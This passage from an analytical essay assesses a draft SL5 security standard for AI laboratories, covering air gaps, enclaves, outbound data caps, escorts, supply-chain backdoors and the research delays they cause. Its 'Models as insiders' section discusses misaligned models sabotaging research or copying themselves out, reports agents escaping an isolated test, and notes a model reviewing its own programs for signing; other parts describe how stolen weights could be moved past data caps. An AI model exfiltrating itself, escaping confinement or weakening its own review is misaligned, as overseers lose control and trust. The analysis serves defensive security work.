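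The draft's answer to tampered software is also incomplete. It does not require two independent builds, so the laboratory could sign a program that an intruder had altered in the build system, as SolarWinds did. A test could miss a backdoor that waits two weeks before acting. The chips also accept any firmware (built-in software) signed by their manufacturer, so an attacker in the manufacturer's build system could get code into every enclave that uses those chips. A backdoor inside an enclave would have trouble communicating with its makers, as SUNBURST did on servers without internet access, but it could still spoil a training run.

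The draft would improve protection against stray copies if suitable chips existed. A crash dump from a server would contain only encrypted weights, because the server never has the readable ones. But the laboratory decides which models need this protection, and it might leave out an early checkpoint or a small model trained on a sensitive model's answers. The draft also does not require a register of copies, so a copy made before the laboratory adopted the standard could remain in ordinary cloud storage.

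The draft mostly avoids Colonial's problem, since a network that has never been connected to the office network cannot depend on it. Two smaller dependencies are among the draft's open questions. Separate secure areas may share power, cooling or fire suppression. The encryption devices between sites are also meant to cut the link if they fail, so one broken device could isolate a whole site unless there is a spare.

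### The same enclave in a connected network

A laboratory could build the same enclave but leave the research network around it connected to the internet. The enclave would keep its signed code, cap on outbound data, guarded building and two-person approvals. Researchers would still have email, web browsers and ordinary offices, and would send requests to the enclave from their usual workstations.

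This would be cheaper because far fewer people and buildings would have to change. The laboratory could protect the research network with ordinary measures. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, and says a laboratory could implement them in 6 to 12 months.

| Route | Where the arrangement stops the intruder | Change from the air-gapped network |
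|---|---|---|
| Vendor access | At the enclave's boundary | Weaker: a vendor's login may open the research network |
| Remote sessions | At the limits on what a request can do | Much weaker: an intruder abroad can use a researcher's workstation to send requests |
| Shared identity | At the enclave's own login, if it has one | Much weaker: an intruder can use any shared account from the internet |
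| Tampered software | At testing or the outbound cap | Much weaker: the build system is online, and a backdoor can pass data out through research machines |
| Outside dependence | At the enclave's boundary, if it has its own support services | Slightly weaker: nothing forces staff to find hidden dependencies |
| Stray copies | At the encryption, if the copy has any | Much weaker outside the enclave; unchanged inside it |

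Protection weakens in all six rows, though for vendors and outside dependence the laboratory can recover most of the loss with rules it should have anyway. The other four lose more because the enclave's boundary becomes the only barrier.

A laboratory whose research network is connected to the internet needs the stricter outbound cap of 0.34 GB a day, even though it makes the enclave more awkward to use. Under the looser cap of 5.5 GB a day, a thief who compresses a 2 TB model to 125 GB can move it out of the enclave in 23 days. On a connected network, he can forward each piece to the internet as it arrives. In the SL5 Network, the pieces would accumulate on a machine with no internet connection, and someone would still have to carry a disk past the guards.

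An intruder can also attack an enclave reachable from the internet more often than an air-gapped network. He can use AI agents to test the enclave's interface every night for a few hundred dollars a run, while each new attempt on an air-gapped network may require another employee, device or infected file.

The laboratory could probably recover some of the loss fairly easily by disconnecting only the machines on which the enclave most depends. These are the build servers for its software and its administrators' workstations, which are far fewer than researchers' computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends isolating management networks and treating the places where checkpoints are stored as highly privileged systems. These measures would help with shared accounts and stray copies. They would help less against a researcher's hijacked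 workstation, so the limits on what her requests can do would still matter most.

The connected arrangement also leaves research ideas exposed. The SL5 Network is meant to protect these as well as the weights, but with the research network online, a thief can steal the ideas without entering the enclave.

### One experiment and its delays

An interpretability researcher may want to know which parts of a model become active when it states something false. On an ordinary network, she would load the model and write a few lines of code, then look at the result and change the code perhaps 15 times in an afternoon.

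Under the draft, she first has to bring in her test sentences from a public collection. They wait in the staging area until the software screens them. If it flags any as possible attempts to manipulate a model, which seems likely for a collection of deceptive statements, a person may have to review them before she can start.

She also has to work in a guarded room. She leaves her phone outside and enters through a double door that stops anyone from following her in. Unless she is a custodian herself, a custodian has to escort her the whole time.

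This escort rule could be one of the most expensive parts of the design. The draft does not specify how many people one custodian may escort. If one custodian can watch five researchers and 200 are at work, the laboratory needs 40 custodians who do little else. It could instead vet most researchers to the highest level, but that would give hundreds of people a status intended for those who look after the weights.

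The researcher writes her code outside the enclave and tries it on a less sensitive model. The draft allows quick experiments like this in the surrounding network, where confined code can run without a full human review. When the code works, she submits it for testing and signing so that it can run on the real weights.

Suppose testing and signing take two hours for each version. All 15 versions would take 30 hours, or nearly four working days. If she can get the answers she needs for 12 of them from the smaller model, the remaining three take six hours. The time saved depends on whether the smaller model behaves like the large one, and she may be doing the experiment because she doesn't know. The laboratory could automate the tests and finish in minutes, but a quick automated test is easier for an attacker to fool.

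Her program is unusually hard to test, because it can look much like a program for stealing weights. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an intruder could run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, even if each operation is harmless by itself. They suggest chips that accept only approved sequences of operations, but list as an open question whether this is feasible for interpretability and other work on the weights.

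Two people may then have to approve the run, if the laboratory has put such experiments on its list. If the program crashes, the researcher can't open an interactive session to find the fault. She has to work it out from a log and submit another version, which takes another two hours.

Finally, her results have to leave the enclave. With a cap of 5.5 GB a day, a 1 GB table takes more than four hours to send, even if nobody else is sending anything. A summary chart takes seconds, but she has to choose in advance what it will summarise. If the chart shows something unexpected, she may need a new program to look more closely.

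In the connected arrangement, she would not need the staging area, the guarded room or an escort. She would still face delays for testing, approval and crashes, and a stricter cap would make her wait longer for large results. The enclave thus mainly slows the people who work directly with weights. The air gap probably burdens a laboratory more overall, because it slows everyone in the research network, including many who never need the weights.

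There seem to be no published measurements of either cost. The project page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* from MATS, a research training programme, lists measuring researchers' productivity under an air gap as work still to be done.

### Models as insiders

Version 0.1 has no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues count as a distinct kind of insider a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the laboratory. They argue that defences against state attackers already cover much of this threat, and they expect later versions to address it more directly.

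The argument is convincing for the outbound cap and the air gap, which limit what either a spy or a model can send out. It is less convincing for the personnel rules, because a laboratory cannot run a background check on a model or escort it. The draft also expects sensitive models to write and run experiments in confined environments in the SL5 Network, but OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test in July 2026. An agent that did the same in the SL5 Network would not reach the internet, but it might reach other researchers' code and data.

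The signing process could be another weak point. A busy laboratory may have a model review the programs that will run in the enclave. If the same model wrote a program, its review is not an independent check, and a person who approves dozens of programs a day may not notice a problem. Using a different model and giving the human reviewer enough time would help, but approval would take longer.

### Whether a laboratory would adopt it

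Critics doubt that any laboratory would accept such strict isolation. One of them, who used to work in formal security, recalls that organisations refused when told what their stated goals required, then usually adopted something much weaker and treated it as equivalent.

Under the draft, a laboratory's own chief security officer or site manager certifies its secure areas. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. An outside assessor certified Target two months before its breach, and self-certification should provide even less assurance than that.

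The Task Force replies that laboratories do not have to work this way yet. It wants them to have the option by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to, though the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months. This answers part of the objection, since managers might accept in an emergency what they would refuse today.

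But even keeping the option open is expensive. Chip makers have to design the security features years before production, and a laboratory cannot quickly add shielding to a finished data centre, so a laboratory that does nothing until 2028 will not have the option. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* argues that waiting would hurt productivity much more, because engineers would have to use whatever the security team could put together quickly. That is probably right if the laboratory eventually switches, but if it never does, it will have paid for secure rooms it did not need.

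The draft's main use case begins when models can automate AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, laboratories will probably not reach SL5 by then. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

In 2026 the US standards agency NIST published its own draft on the security of AI data centres and took comments until 25 September. The draft is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that earlier NIST standards became conditions of government contracts. If this draft does too, a laboratory that would not otherwise isolate its research network might do so to keep a large customer.

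### Whether it would withstand a top state service

Critics also think the isolation could fail even if a laboratory fully adopted it. They doubt that anyone could keep a file that is used daily safe for two years against a top-priority operation by a leading state. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such an operation, and the problems they list as unresolved support some of the critics' doubts.

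Vetting is one weakness. A company can interview an applicant's references and search the records legally open to it, but it can't do everything that a government clearance involves. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor staff, and it is unclear how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard. A state intelligence service with years to prepare could try to place or recruit a custodian, who can enter the guarded rooms without an escort. Under the two-person rules, it would probably also need to recruit or deceive a second person.

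Thiergart and colleagues think that laboratories may need help from the government, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further, arguing that the US government must treat the security of leading laboratories as a national security responsibility. Government vetting would probably be more thorough, but it could also give officials a say in whom a laboratory may employ, which some laboratories would resist.

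The other is long-distance links, where even two encryption devices in a row may not protect a connection between cities from the most capable states. If they cannot, a laboratory would have to give up the links and carry data between sites on disks, and researchers in a distant office would have to move closer to the data centre.

A narrower design avoids some of these problems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, with one-way data links and fixed software, and says that developers can build them today with proven technology. Two years earlier, RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The 2026 claim does not extend to training or research, and the interpretability researcher with 15 versions of her program could not work in one of these facilities. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response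 and pilot projects, because their limited connections and restricted access make them unsuitable for general use.

The most useful new evidence may come from the Task Force, which is building prototype data centres in coordination with leading laboratories, according to MATS. Skilled testers could attack a prototype to show whether its boundaries hold against them, though not whether they would hold against a state with a billion dollars. The effect on productivity is easier to measure. A worried laboratory might accept the air gap if researchers in a prototype lose a tenth of their working time, but if they lose half, few laboratories are likely to adopt it unless a theft or a government forces them to.
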